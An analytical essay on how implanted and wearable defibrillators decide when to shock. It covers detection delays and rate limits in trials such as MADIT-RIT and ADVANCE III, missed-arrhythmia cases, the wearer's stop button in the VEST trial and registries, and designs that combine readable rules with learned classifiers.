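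Pacing delays the shock unless the device paces while charging, and it can't end VF. It can also make matters worse. In one of Thøgersen and colleagues' cases, pacing slowed a VT to 180–189 beats per minute. That was below the device's limit of 200, so the device recorded the episode as over, and the VT probably then turned into VF.

The last check limits the number of shocks, so a device that misclassifies a normal fast heartbeat can't keep repeating the mistake. Subcutaneous devices can deliver up to five shocks per episode, according to Adduci and colleagues. In the EFFORTLESS registry, which analyzed clusters of arrhythmias separately, one shock ended 88.5% of 192 episodes and up to five ended 97.4%. With a limit of one shock, the devices would have failed to end 17 more episodes. A limit per episode doesn't cap the total, since the count can start again with the next episode.

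### MADIT-RIT: slower to act, fewer deaths

MADIT-RIT (Moss et al., 2012) compared a higher rate limit and a longer wait with conventional settings in 1,500 primary-prevention patients, followed for an average of 1.4 years.

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Wait at 170 to 199 beats per minute | 2.5 seconds | no treatment | 60 seconds |
| Wait at 200 to 249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
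| Wait at 250 and above | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Patients whose first therapy was inappropriate | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Hazard ratio for a first inappropriate therapy (95% interval) | – | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.15 to 0.40) |
| Deaths | 34 | 16 | 21 |
| Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) | – | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85) | 0.56 (0.30 to 1.02) |

Both cautious settings cut inappropriate therapy by more than three-quarters, mostly by reducing unnecessary pacing. The share of patients who received an inappropriate shock fell less, from 6% to 3%.

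The fall in deaths surprised many cardiologists, who still disagree about its cause. The drop in wrong shocks is too small to be the main cause.

The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that pacing itself may do harm, and calls the results hypothesis-generating. There were only 71 deaths across the three arms, and the confidence interval for the delayed arm just includes no effect, so chance may also have played a part. In *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues searched the trial's data for factors linked to death because its cause remained "incompletely evaluated".

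### ADVANCE III and the guidelines

ADVANCE III tested the effect of the wait alone. Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 1,902 patients to a rule of 18 of 24 intervals or 30 of 40. All devices had the same rate limit, about 188 beats per minute. At that rate, 18 intervals take 5.8 seconds and 30 take 9.6, so the longer rule added about four seconds.

The main outcome was the total number of pacing episodes and shocks, justified or not (NEJM, *Longer Detection Time Helps Prevent Unnecessary ICD Shocks*, 2013). The rates below are from the American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014).

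| Per 100 patient-years | 30 of 40 | 18 of 24 | Rate ratio or p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All therapies | 42 | 67 | 0.63 (0.51 to 0.78) |
| Pacing | 23 | 37 | 0.58 (0.47 to 0.72) |
| Hospital admissions | 42.1 | 51.7 | P = 0.03 |
| Fainting | 3.1 | 1.9 | P = 0.22 |
| Deaths | 5.5 | 6.3 | P = 0.50 |

The ratio for shocks was 0.77 (0.59 to 1.01), so the evidence is weaker for shocks than for pacing. The longer wait may also have caused some fainting. The difference in fainting could be due to chance, but the figures are also consistent with about one extra faint per 100 patient-years.

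Deaths hardly differed between the two groups in ADVANCE III. The American College of Cardiology suggests that the trial may have missed the effect seen in MADIT-RIT because the delays were different. That could explain the result in MADIT-RIT's delayed arm, but the high-rate arm waited only 2.5 seconds and had the larger fall in deaths. If the effect is real, the high-rate arm's result was probably due to its rate limit, which ADVANCE III kept the same in both groups. Deaths fell significantly in a later analysis of the 545 ADVANCE III patients with single-chamber devices, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ADVANCEIII Trial Shows Better Outcomes With Long Detection Programming in Single Chamber* (2017), but this subgroup result is weaker evidence than the null result in the whole trial.

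Cardiology societies adopted the cautious approach in 2015. For primary prevention, their consensus statement recommends long detection times and setting the slowest treated rate between 185 and 200 beats per minute. *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement on optimal implantable* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020) revised the advice for particular manufacturers' devices. In an editorial on MADIT-RIT, which Stuart quotes in *AHA*, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic told doctors to wait for certainty before treating. He accepted that this would cause "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" because he expected patients to live longer overall.

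### Shocks that come late or not at all

Thøgersen and colleagues collected cases of this underdetection. Between April 2015 and January 2017, ten patients at four institutions had VF that a normally functioning implant treated late or not at all. Five died, four needed a shock from an external defibrillator, and the implant eventually rescued one.

In nine of the ten, the VF did not meet the device's programmed criteria. Seven of those nine had rate limits that followed the general recommendations, but no published trial of that manufacturer's devices had tested them. A limit of 200 beats per minute had worked in Boston Scientific implants, but it is stricter in Medtronic's, which allow fewer slow intervals in their count. Thøgersen and colleagues judged that a tested limit would have led to prompt treatment in at least four cases.

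It is unclear how common such failures are. The trials and cohorts of cautious settings reported no deaths from untreated VT or VF among the 6,414 patients with those settings. If that count is right, the rate over the length of those studies was probably no higher than about 1 in 2,100. But at the two institutions that tracked every death among their implant patients, untreated VF caused 5 of the 47 deaths, and all 5 were among the 9 sudden deaths.

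Studies can miss these deaths because doctors rarely read the data from an implant after the patient has died. *When ICDs Do Not Deliver* argues that this skews the evidence towards survivors. The review gives the example of Medtronic's rule for comparing beat shapes, which recognised 98.6% of VT in one study but only 90% in another that used the lead in the heart's upper chambers to identify the true rhythm.

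The review also describes more recent failures. Reports to the FDA of implants that failed to treat VT or VF rose faster than the number of implants from 2019 to 2023. In MADIT-CRT, investigators read the devices of 24 patients who had died suddenly. Four devices had failed to give a shock, and in two other patients pacing had set off a fatal arrhythmia. At Barts Heart Centre in London, an internal check of 849 patients found no missed arrhythmias, but the centre later read 21 implants after death and found six that had given no shock during VT or VF. These shares probably exaggerate the problem, since doctors tend to read a device when a death looks suspicious. Six known cases are few among the more than 4,000 patients the Barts clinic follows, but nobody knows how many cases went unread.

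### How sensible gates block a shock together

Four gates that each block 1% of needed shocks will together block 3.9% if they are independent, and 1% if they all block the same patients' shocks. Both figures assume that each gate behaves the same in combination as it does alone, which was not true in several of Thøgersen and colleagues' cases.

A 75-year-old man developed ventricular tachycardia, and his heart rate jumped by 19% at the start. His implanted defibrillator required a jump of 20%, so it classified the rhythm as supraventricular and withheld treatment. Thirteen minutes later he was in ventricular fibrillation, but the device missed some of the weak beats and measured only 217 beats per minute. At that rate it applied a stability rule, which classifies irregular rhythms as supraventricular. Ventricular fibrillation is irregular, so the device withheld treatment again, and he died.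 Each of the two checks is meant to prevent a common kind of wrong shock.

In a 66-year-old man, the recheck during charging cancelled the shock. The device had correctly detected VF, but it then missed several weak beats and counted five long intervals, which it treated as recovery. The fifth lasted 332 milliseconds and counted as long because his device's limit was 315 milliseconds (190 beats per minute). Under the limit tested in a trial, 333 milliseconds (180 beats per minute), that interval would not have counted, and he would have received the shock.

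One automatic check can also change another's settings. A 41-year-old man's implanted defibrillator double-counted beats during ventricular fibrillation and wrongly flagged its lead as faulty. This triggered a safety feature that raised the detection threshold from 18 of 24 intervals to 30 of 40 during his cardiac arrest, and he needed two external shocks.

In most of these cases, one weak signal affected several gates at once. Missed beats make the measured rate too low and the rhythm look irregular, and they can also reset the counter or look like recovery. A designer who tests each gate on clear signals won't see this. Eight of the ten patients had their devices tested at implantation, and all eight devices detected VF reliably with the settings that later failed.

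Waiting can also weaken the signal. In seven of the eight patients whose first rhythm was known, the VF began as a VT that the device had not treated. VF that follows a long VT can be slower and harder to detect, so a gate that delays treating the VT may worsen the signal that the next gate receives.

### Choosing gates within a limit on delay

Suppose a wearable defibrillator must give its shock within 30 seconds of a cardiac arrest. A designer could choose its gates as follows:

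1. **Divide up the time.** Thirty seconds already costs about 4.3 points of survival, and charging takes eight of them. If charging starts after the fourth "shock" verdict in a "4 of 5" rule, the device gives the shock after 28 seconds, but a single misread window raises this to 33. If charging starts after the third verdict, the shock comes after 23 seconds, or 28 with a misread window. The price is about three needless charges a month, which drain the battery.
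2. **Find out how long the errors last.** Long recordings of ordinary wear show what causes false verdicts, how often and for how long. A persistence rule is the right gate only for errors that usually pass within the time available.
3. **Compare gates for the remaining errors.** Take the loose electrode from earlier, with 100 wrong shocks per 1,000 patient-months. At H = 0.02, these do as much harm as two deaths. In the same period, ten wearers have an arrest. Waiting five more minutes would prevent the wrong shocks but cost about 4.3 lives. A contact check that stopped 95% of the wrong shocks and 1% of the needed ones would prevent harm equal to 1.9 deaths and cost 0.05 lives.
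4. **Test all the gates together.** The test should use recordings of real arrests, including VF after a long VT, and repeat them with weaker signals, missing beats and added noise. If a gate raises the number of missed arrests by more than it did alone, it is interacting with another.
5. **Limit how long a gate can block.** The designer can let rate alone decide above a certain speed, as in subcutaneous devices, or let a veto expire after a set time. An expiring veto would bring back some wrong shocks during long runs of atrial fibrillation, so the designer should count those and repeat the comparison in step 3.

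## Letting a person stop the action

A conscious wearer of a wearable defibrillator can stop a shock by pressing the response button. The evidence for this comes from the LifeVest, which is rule-based, but the button would work the same way with a learned classifier.

### How the button works

According to *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, the LifeVest takes 5 to 6 seconds to recognise a fast rhythm and another 10 to confirm it. The alarms then start and repeat for as long as the device detects the rhythm. Doctors choose how long the device waits before the shock. In the German hospital study *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators*, they set this wait to 25 seconds for ventricular fibrillation and usually 60 seconds for ventricular tachycardia.

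The button tests whether the wearer is conscious. A wearer in VF soon passes out, can't press it, and receives the shock, while a wearer with a loose electrode is awake and can press it to stop the shock. The loose electrode may keep the classifier wrong for longer than any persistence rule can delay the shock, but it doesn't affect the wearer's ability to press the button.

### Stopping a shock during a real arrhythmia

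Some people stay awake during VT, so they can stop a shock that the device would be right to give, and this is common. The table combines the Swiss registry with two other studies of wearables: the WEARIT-II-Europe registry, reported in *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator*, and the Heart Failure Optimization study, reported in *Therapy duration and improvement of ventricular function in de novo heart failure*.

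| Study | Real VT or VF | Wearer stopped the shock | Device gave a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEARIT-II-Europe, 781 patients | 37 episodes | 24 | 13 |
| Swiss registry, 456 patients | 111 episodes | 89 | 17 |
| Heart Failure Optimization, 1,300 patients | 24 patients | 17 | 7 |

The other five Swiss episodes lasted less than 30 seconds.

In WEARIT-II-Europe, wearers also stopped shocks in 23 episodes of fast rhythms from the upper chambers, while two patients received a wrong shock for atrial fibrillation. The button therefore prevented 23 of 25 wrong shocks (92%), but also 24 of 37 shocks for ventricular rhythms (65%). An automatic gate that blocked 65% of such shocks would be unacceptable, but the button did no obvious harm because the people who pressed it were awake. Two patients in the registry died while they had the device, one of heart failure and one of kidney failure. However,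 the 24 ventricular episodes came from just 12 patients, too few to show that pressing during VT is safe.

### Shocks, presses and deaths in VEST

*Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues, 2018) reports VEST, the only randomised trial of a wearable defibrillator. It enrolled 2,302 people with weak hearts who had just had a heart attack. For 90 days, 1,524 of them had a LifeVest as well as the usual treatment, and 778 had the usual treatment alone. Zoll, which makes the LifeVest, paid for much of the trial but had no part in the analysis.

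| Device group (1,524 people) | Participants |
|---|---|
| Received an appropriate shock | 20 |
| Received an inappropriate shock | 9 |
| Stopped a shock with the button | 69 |
| Died within 90 days | 48 |
| Were wearing the vest when they died | 12 |

Healio (2018), covering the earlier conference presentation, reported that 10 participants received inappropriate shocks and 70 stopped one. The published count of 69 participants who stopped a shock is based only on alarms that had lasted more than 30 seconds. Fifteen of the 69 stopped more than five shocks each.

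The shocks ended the arrhythmia in all 20 participants who needed one, but six of them later died. Three of those six had used the button to stop a shock only minutes before the device delivered one. These are the closest cases here to documented deaths from pressing the button, although Olgin and colleagues don't say that the press caused them. If VF began just after the press, a three-minute delay would have lowered the chance of survival by about 25 percentage points. If the wearer stayed awake in VT until shortly before the shock, the press barely delayed treatment of the VF, but an earlier shock might have ended the VT before it turned into VF.

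Only nine of the 25 deaths that the trial's experts attributed to arrhythmia happened while the participant was wearing the vest. In four of those nine, the device had given a shock and restored a normal rhythm, but the arrhythmia came back or the heart failed. In the other five, it recorded no fast ventricular rhythm, so a shock would probably not have helped.

In the trial, 1.6% of the device group and 2.4% of the control group died from arrhythmia. The relative risk was 0.67, with a confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.21, so the trial doesn't show whether the vest prevents these deaths.

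Participants in the VEST trial wore the defibrillator vest for a median of 18 hours a day, but few wore it for about 18 hours. *Impact of Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Compliance on Outcomes in the VEST Trial* (Olgin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that about half typically wore it for at least 22 hours a day, while a third typically didn't wear it at all. Registries often report about 23 hours, but *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* explains that they stop counting when someone gives up the vest, whereas VEST counted the remaining days as zero. VEST participants who were still using the vest also wore it for about 23 hours a day.

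When the 2020 analysis followed people only until they stopped wearing the vest, deaths from arrhythmia were 62% lower than in the control group. But non-sudden deaths were 91% lower, and a defibrillator can't prevent most of those. People who kept wearing the vest were probably healthier or took better care of themselves, so the 62% figure likely overstates the benefit.

### Other ways the button can fail

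The device can't detect who presses the button. A relative frightened by the siren could press it while the wearer is unconscious, and the device would treat the press as a sign that the wearer is awake. The voice warning is meant to keep bystanders away, but it also tells them a shock is coming, which may make some want to stop it.

A sleeping, confused or very deaf wearer may not respond to a false alarm. The button then provides no protection, and the warning period only delays the wrong shock. Nine participants in VEST and nine patients in the Heart Failure Optimization study received at least one wrong shock that the button had not stopped. In the Heart Failure Optimization study, the causes were atrial fibrillation in five patients and miscounted signals in four. A half-conscious wearer might also press the button by reflex after the heart has stopped pumping.

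A longer response time gives a sleeping wearer a better chance of waking up, but it also delays the shock for someone in VF. If survival falls by 8.5 percentage points a minute, a 25-second delay lowers it by about 3.5 points and a 60-second delay by 8.5. This is a good reason to allow more time in the slower VT range, where the wearer is more likely to be awake.

### How often the alarms sound

VEST participants had 57,451 alarms in about 1.77 million hours of wear, or one every 31 hours. Half of the alarms lasted 7 seconds or less. Almost three-quarters of the device group had at least one alarm, and about one in ten had more than 100 in 90 days.

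In the Swiss registry, 324 of 456 patients had a total of 10,653 alarms. Reviewers read the 2,996 recordings that lasted at least 30 seconds and found VT or VF in only 111 of them. Electrical noise and other artefacts caused about 91%. No one received a wrong shock.

The German study found 3,019 false alarms in 78 of 134 patients, and again none led to a wrong shock. Patients stopped 61% of the alarms by pressing a button, and the rest ended without a press. One patient had 1,438 alarms, nearly half the total.

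A low rate of wrong shocks can be misleading because it reflects both the device and what its wearer does. The Swiss wearers received no wrong shocks even though the detector produced nearly 2,900 long false detections, partly because people pressed the button.

### Do false alarms make people stop wearing the vest?

We might expect people with more alarms to wear the vest less, but none of the three studies found this.

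| Study | Link between alarms and daily wear |
|---|---|
| Swiss registry | None: 20.8 hours with at least three alarms a month, 20.7 with fewer (P = 0.785) |
| German hospital study | People who wore the vest longer had somewhat more false alarms (correlation 0.25) |
| VEST | Each extra alarm, averaged over the previous week, went with 0.68 more hours of wear a day |

The 2020 VEST analysis suggests that alarms may remind people that the device is doing something important. A simpler explanation is that people who wear the vest for more hours have more chances to hear an alarm, and those who wore it a lot last week will probably do so this week. In the Swiss comparison, heavy use could also produce more alarms, which could hide a tendency for alarms to discourage use.

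Averages can also hide the few people who stop wearing the vest. In the German study, two patients stopped early because of false alarms, and one man who stopped because of frequent artefacts then died suddenly. The false alarms may have contributed to a missed cardiac arrest.

Actual shocks were followed by a much larger drop in use. In VEST, a wrong shock in the previous week was associated with 8.7 fewer hours of wear a day and 11 times the odds of giving up the vest (interval 3.4 to 35.7). About 1% of participants gave up on an average day, so odds 11 times higher would mean roughly half give up within a week of a wrong shock. That estimate is based on nine people and could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly nine-tenths. Even the low end is far above the 1% used earlier as the middle estimate for giving up a defibrillator, probably because a vest is much easier to abandon than an implant.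 The button turns wrong shocks into alarms, so it may keep more people protected.

The alarms still do harm. The Swiss paper cites a small study in which 48% of wearers had disturbed sleep and 29% feared a shock, and fear was more common among those with frequent alarms. But 64% said the vest made them feel safe. The German team noticed that patients who had to press repeatedly often developed a fast heartbeat from stress. A heart rate above the VT limit, usually 150 to 160 beats per minute, could cause another false alarm.

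### Public defibrillators: pressing to give the shock

A semi-automated public defibrillator, by contrast, gives no shock unless the operator presses a button. This default works because the operator is awake and standing next to the patient. A vest shocks unless the wearer stops it, because the wearer can't ask for a shock during an arrest.

The operator usually can't judge the heart rhythm better than the machine can. An operator can see whether the patient is moving or breathing, but someone has normally checked this before attaching the pads. The button press is therefore a weak check on the classifier, and the harm from the delay it adds is easy to underestimate. In the earlier public defibrillator example, a "shock" verdict was right 97% of the time. Of 1,000 such verdicts, 30 would be wrong, and at H = 0.02 those shocks would do as much harm as 0.6 deaths. If every operator hesitated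 for ten seconds, the delay would cause about 14 deaths among the other 970 patients.

A fully automatic model, such as the Avive, avoids that hesitation. However, an operator can also make sure that nobody is touching the patient, and the calculation leaves out the danger of shocking someone who is. A fully automatic device relies on its warning and on people moving away in time. If it gives a clear warning and a short countdown, automatic delivery seems better for untrained bystanders, who are more likely to hesitate. For a trained crew that presses the button at once, the difference should be small.

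### When a human stop is worth having

The wearer's button is useful because wearers know they are awake, which the ECG doesn't show. If wearers have ten arrests per 1,000 patient-months, close to the rate of appropriate shocks in VEST, waiting 25 seconds for the wearer to respond causes about 0.35 extra deaths, as much harm as 18 wrong shocks at H = 0.02. In the German study, wearers stopped at least 1,200 false alarms per 1,000 patient-months by hand, even excluding the patient who had 1,438. Many would have ended without a shock anyway, but the wait is worthwhile if more than about 1 in 70 would have led to one.

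That calculation treats an alarm as harmless. Suppose instead that an alarm is one-hundredth as bad as a wrong shock. The median Swiss patient had three alarms a month. At that rate, alarms would do as much harm as 30 wrong shocks per 1,000 patient-months. In VEST, about four participants per 1,000 months of wear received a wrong shock. On this assumption, the alarms do more harm than the wrong shocks that remain, so a designer who counts only shocks would overlook most of the harm.

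The button is still better than no button, but it mostly leaves people with frequent alarms to correct the classifier's errors themselves. They have to correct each one within seconds, including at night, and are least able to do so when they are ill or confused. Fewer alarms would help them more than a longer response time. In the German study, patients with a stronger ECG signal had fewer artefacts, so refitting the vest may be enough for some of them. Others need a better detector, which the makers of a newer wearable set out to test in a study called ACE-DETECT.

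## Combining transparent rules with a learned model

A manufacturer that wants a better detector can keep its hand-written rules and add a learned model. How this hybrid design combines the two to make a decision determines which errors become rarer and which become more common.

### Ways to share the decision

In one arrangement, the rules select cases and the model classifies them. A device could track only the heart rate until the rate passes a limit, then start running the model. This saves battery because the model is idle for most of the day. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, a 2025 review, describes learned models that refine the alerts raised by an implant's rules.

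The model can also classify every window, with rules that can override its output. If the rules and the model use the same signal, the order in which they run doesn't change the errors, because a shock requires both, but it does affect testing. If the rules run first and pass on only fast rhythms, the model has to tell fast rhythms apart, and high specificity on quiet heartbeats is little evidence that it can.

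Alternatively, either the rule or the learned model can trigger the shock. A designer might let the model decide at most heart rates but keep a rule, like the one in subcutaneous defibrillators, that triggers a shock based on rate alone above 220 beats per minute.

In the Simplex architecture, the learned model controls the system until a monitor detects trouble, and then a simpler, trusted program takes over.

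### How each arrangement changes the errors

Let f be the chance of a false trigger in a harmless episode and m the chance of missing a true event, with R for the rules and M for the model. If their errors are independent:

- **Both must agree:** false triggers = fR × fM, missed events = mR + mM − mR × mM
- **Either suffices:** false triggers = fR + fM − fR × fM, missed events = mR × mM

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 episodes of fast rhythm, 200 need a shock and 800 don't. The rules have an assumed sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 90%, and the model has 99% and 95%. The last column converts both types of error into deaths, using the earlier values of 0.5 per missed event and 0.02 per wrong shock.

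| Arrangement | Wrong shocks | Missed events | Harm, in equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 80 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Model alone | 40 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Both must agree | 4 | 6 | 3.1 |
| Either suffices | 116 | 0.04 | 2.3 |
| Model with a cautious veto | 20 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Requiring agreement removes nearly all the wrong shocks, but it does more harm than the model alone because it triples the misses. At these values, a veto is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 25 wrong shocks for every needed shock it blocks. The rules prevent 36 wrong shocks and block four needed ones, a ratio of nine to one.

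The cautious veto in the last row blocks a shock only on the clearest evidence. It stops only half of the model's wrong shocks but lets through 99.9% of true events, so it prevents 20 wrong shocks and blocks 0.2 needed ones. A poor classifier can therefore make a good veto, as long as it almost never blocks a needed shock. A second trigger must instead rarely fire by mistake. Using the rules as a second trigger here would prevent two misses but add 76 wrong shocks, which is too many.

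The rules and the model probably don't err independently, because they usually read the same electrodes. Suppose the rules also misclassify half of the 40 episodes in which the model triggers wrongly. "Both must agree" then gives 20 wrong shocks instead of four, and "either suffices" gives 100 instead of 116. Overlap in false triggers therefore makes agreement less useful as a safeguard, though the two figures add up to 120 whatever the overlap. Overlap in misses makes a second trigger less useful, and if the rules miss the same two events as the model, the second trigger saves nobody.

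*GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating critical engineering work, notes that identical backup copies of a program share its faults, and that the established defence in nuclear control systems is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. Rules and a learned model are different designs, so combining them helps when the error lies in the reasoning, but not much when a loose electrode has spoiled the signal they both use.

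### Falling back on a trusted program

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of a Simplex system: a high-performance controller for normal operation, which has no safety guarantee; a simple safe controller that can handle dangerous situations; and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used the design to test new controllers on critical systems and to update them while they ran. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the design for learned systems because nobody can yet fully verify realistic ones before release.

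The design fits steering or flight better than it fits a defibrillator. A monitor can take control from a robot that is drifting towards a wall and steer it back, but it can't take back a shock, so it has to intervene when the classifier decides, before the device delivers the shock. A safe controller is also harder to find for a defibrillator, because switching the device off isn't safe. The best candidate is probably an established set of detection rules with a known record.

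The monitor could check whether the electrodes have good contact, or whether the signal resembles the model's training data, and hand the doubtful episodes to the rules. Suppose it hands over 80 of the 800 harmless episodes above, including 30 of the model's 40 wrong shocks. If the rules give 16 wrong shocks in those 80, the total falls from 40 to 26. If the same noise causes them to give 40, the total rises to 50. A designer can't tell which will happen from the rules' average specificity, and so has to test the rules on the episodes the monitor would hand over.

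A Simplex system also lets the learned controller act only in states from which the safe controller can provably recover, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. If the proof is too cautious, the system switches to the safe controller when it doesn't need to. Their remedy for mobile robots is to recompute the safe region as conditions change and to choose among several safe controllers. In a defibrillator, each needless switch would move the decision from the better detector to the worse one.

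### How the Jewel decides

The Jewel wearable patch already combines a learned model with fixed rules. The FDA summary describes the sequence:

1. The device records a segment of several seconds of ECG, and a random forest classifies it as shockable or non-shockable.
2. After a set number of shockable segments in a row, an alarm sequence starts, and the wearer can defer the shock.
3. The device continues to analyse the rhythm.
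4. It then waits another 8 seconds to give the wearer time to respond.
5. If the wearer hasn't deferred the shock, the device delivers 150 joules. It tries to time the shock to the R wave, and shocks without timing if it can't find regular R waves.
6. If the rhythm is still shockable, the alarm starts again, and up to four more shocks of 162 joules can follow. A non-shockable rhythm resets the sequence.

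Anyone can read and check most of this chain. For example, if survival falls by 8.5 percentage points a minute, the 8 seconds lower it by about 1.1 points. The number of segments is a fixed setting too, though the FDA describes it only as "predetermined".

The exception is the forest's output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. The Jewel's detector is proprietary, and a forest of many trees is usually also too complicated to comprehend.

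The rules applied after the forest's classification can only delay or stop a shock, so if the forest misclassifies a cardiac arrest from start to finish, nothing in the published sequence corrects the error. A simple rate rule could act as a second trigger, but signal noise might then cause many more wrong shocks.

The timing rule in step 5 reduces the harm of wrong shocks but not their number. If the forest misclassifies an orderly fast rhythm, the device can probably still find the R waves and avoid the moment after a beat when a shock can start VF.

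The forest's performance in tests and in the trial is a separate matter. An early human study, *First human safety and effectiveness study of defibrillation*, provides no further evidence of that performance because an operator controlled the shock in the modified device that patients received.

### Putting the rules into the training

Rules can also shape the model during training. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) tried this in *KnowSafe*, using simulations of an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic person's blood glucose and adjusts an insulin pump every five minutes. An insulin overdose can cause seizures, coma or death, and the insulin can't be removed once delivered.

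KnowSafe sits between the controller and the pump. Neural networks predict the person's glucose for the next half hour and the next two hours. If a prediction leaves the safe range, the program plans a path back and replaces the controller's commands. During training, the networks receive a penalty for breaking medical rules:

total error = η × error on the data + (1 − η) × penalty for broken rules

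The weight η, between 0 and 1, sets how much the data count relative to the rules. One rule is to stop insulin when glucose is below a set level. The planner also applies rules directly and rejects any path on which glucose would change faster than the body allows.

Zhou and colleagues ran 17,640 simulations of 12.5 hours each, with 20 patient profiles, and injected a fault or an attack into the controller each time. The fault or attack led to unsafe glucose in 6,545 of the simulations. KnowSafe prevented 92.8% of these hazards, compared with 50.9% for the rules alone and 52.7% for networks of the same design trained without the rules. The rules alone can specify more insulin but not how much, while the networks alone give an exact dose that may break a rule.

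In the other 11,095 simulations, KnowSafe activated falsely in 5.4% and caused no new hazards. A learned program that the team adapted from robotic vehicles activated falsely in 96.9% and caused new hazards in 21.3%. This comparison favors KnowSafe because the other program was originally designed for a different field. The rules alone activated falsely about twice as often as the networks trained without rules, but caused far fewer new hazards, which suggests that a false trigger does less harm when a medical rule limits the action.

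Training with the rules reduced both missed hazards and false alarms. In the more realistic of the two simulators, the short-range network missed 4.5% of hazards without the rules and none with them, while its false alarms fell from 8.2% to 1.2%. A veto can only remove alarms, so it can't reduce missed hazards. But a penalty in training doesn't guarantee that the finished network obeys the rule, so a designer who needs a guarantee still has to check each command before the pump carries it out.

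A false activation in 5.4% of 12.5-hour runs is about one every ten days. The rate could be higher or lower in ordinary use, when the controller has no fault. The simulated patients also didn't eat or exercise, both of which change glucose a great deal. An artificial pancreas has minutes or hours to correct a mistake, so the result is only weak evidence about a device that shocks within a minute.

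### Learned models that would hold back a shock

Two research groups have trained models that could stop an implant from giving unnecessary therapy. One group digitised 54 recordings, from 49 cases, that implants had stored just before giving therapy. Cardiologists had judged whether each therapy was appropriate. The group reduced each recording to two scores, one based on beat timing and one on methods from chaos theory, then fitted a straight or curved boundary between the appropriate and inappropriate cases.

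With the best choice of time window, the curved boundary misclassified one of the 54 recordings, or about 2%, compared with error rates of up to 25% in recent studies of existing devices. But one error in 54 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, and picking the best window after seeing the results makes the error rate look lower than it is. The recordings all came from episodes that the implants had treated, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle the many rhythms that implants already don't treat.

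The curved boundary had the lower overall error rate, but most of its errors were missed dangerous rhythms, while most of the straight boundary's errors were false positives. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a wrong shock, the straight boundary could be the better choice.

The other model addresses true VT that would stop by itself. Sau, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning-derived cycle length variability metrics predict spontaneously terminating ventricular tachycardia*, collected 69 episodes from 27 patients at a London hospital trust. Of these, 36 stopped without treatment and 33 were "sustained", meaning the implant treated them with pacing or a shock. The intervals between beats varied more in the episodes that stopped without treatment. A random forest used six measurements from the first ten intervals, about 3.4 seconds of signal, to predict which group each episode belonged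 to.

The model was right 77% of the time (interval 67 to 87%). The published sensitivity and specificity imply that it correctly classified 26 of the 33 sustained episodes and 27 of the 36 others. Used as a veto, it would have delayed treatment in the seven sustained episodes it misclassified. It would not have prevented any shocks in the 27 episodes it correctly predicted would stop, because existing settings had already left them untreated. A veto could only help in treated episodes that would have stopped if the device had waited, and these data can't identify them.

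The labels also depend partly on the device settings. The slowest heart rate that triggered treatment was typically 160 beats per minute in the sustained group and 185 in the other, so some episodes may have been labelled "sustained" only because the device was set to treat at a lower rate. Sau and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating and want larger tests in other hospitals.

They propose using the model more cautiously than its accuracy might suggest. The device would delay treatment only for the most variable episodes, mainly at slower rates. Above an upper rate limit, a rule that anyone can read would prevent the model from withholding therapy at all. This would limit the harm from a wrong prediction, because VF and some dangerous forms of VT are also irregular, and the model might mistake that irregularity for a sign that the rhythm is about to stop.

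### What a readable rule makes possible

The main advantage of readable rules comes after something has gone wrong. *Inappropriate Detection of a Supraventricular Tachycardia as Dual Tachycardia* (Thachil, Chennapragada and Calambur, 2014) describes a 60-year-old man who was repeatedly shocked in error four years after receiving a Medtronic implant. He had atrial flutter, in which the upper chambers of the heart beat fast and regularly, and every second beat reached his ventricles.

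The implant uses a set of rules called PR Logic to compare the two chambers. At first it correctly classified the rhythm as supraventricular. Then one beat travelled to the ventricles differently, and the device classified the rhythm as a VT as well as the flutter. It tried pacing, which failed, and then gave a shock.

To find the reason, the doctors calculated by hand the P-R intervals the device had used. A P-R interval is the time from a beat in the upper chambers to the next beat in the ventricles. PR Logic checks the last eight intervals, and if at least four differ from their average by 40 milliseconds or more, it classifies the chambers as beating independently. If the ventricles are also beating regularly, it adds a diagnosis of VT.

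When the upper chambers beat twice for each ventricular beat, the device always measured from the later beat, although the earlier one often reaches the ventricles. In this man, the later beat almost coincided with the ventricular beat, so a tiny shift could change the measured interval from about 0 to about 180 milliseconds. If four intervals are 0 and four are 180, the average is 90, and all eight differ from it by far more than 40 milliseconds, so the device treats the two chambers as independent even though they are linked.

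A P-R interval of 0 to 20 milliseconds is physically impossible, because the signal takes longer to travel. Thachil and colleagues therefore proposed a minimum P-R interval. Engineers can predict what this change would do, because it affects only episodes that contain such short intervals. To correct the same error in a random forest, they would have to collect similar recordings, retrain the model and test it again on everything, because retraining can change how it classifies other episodes.

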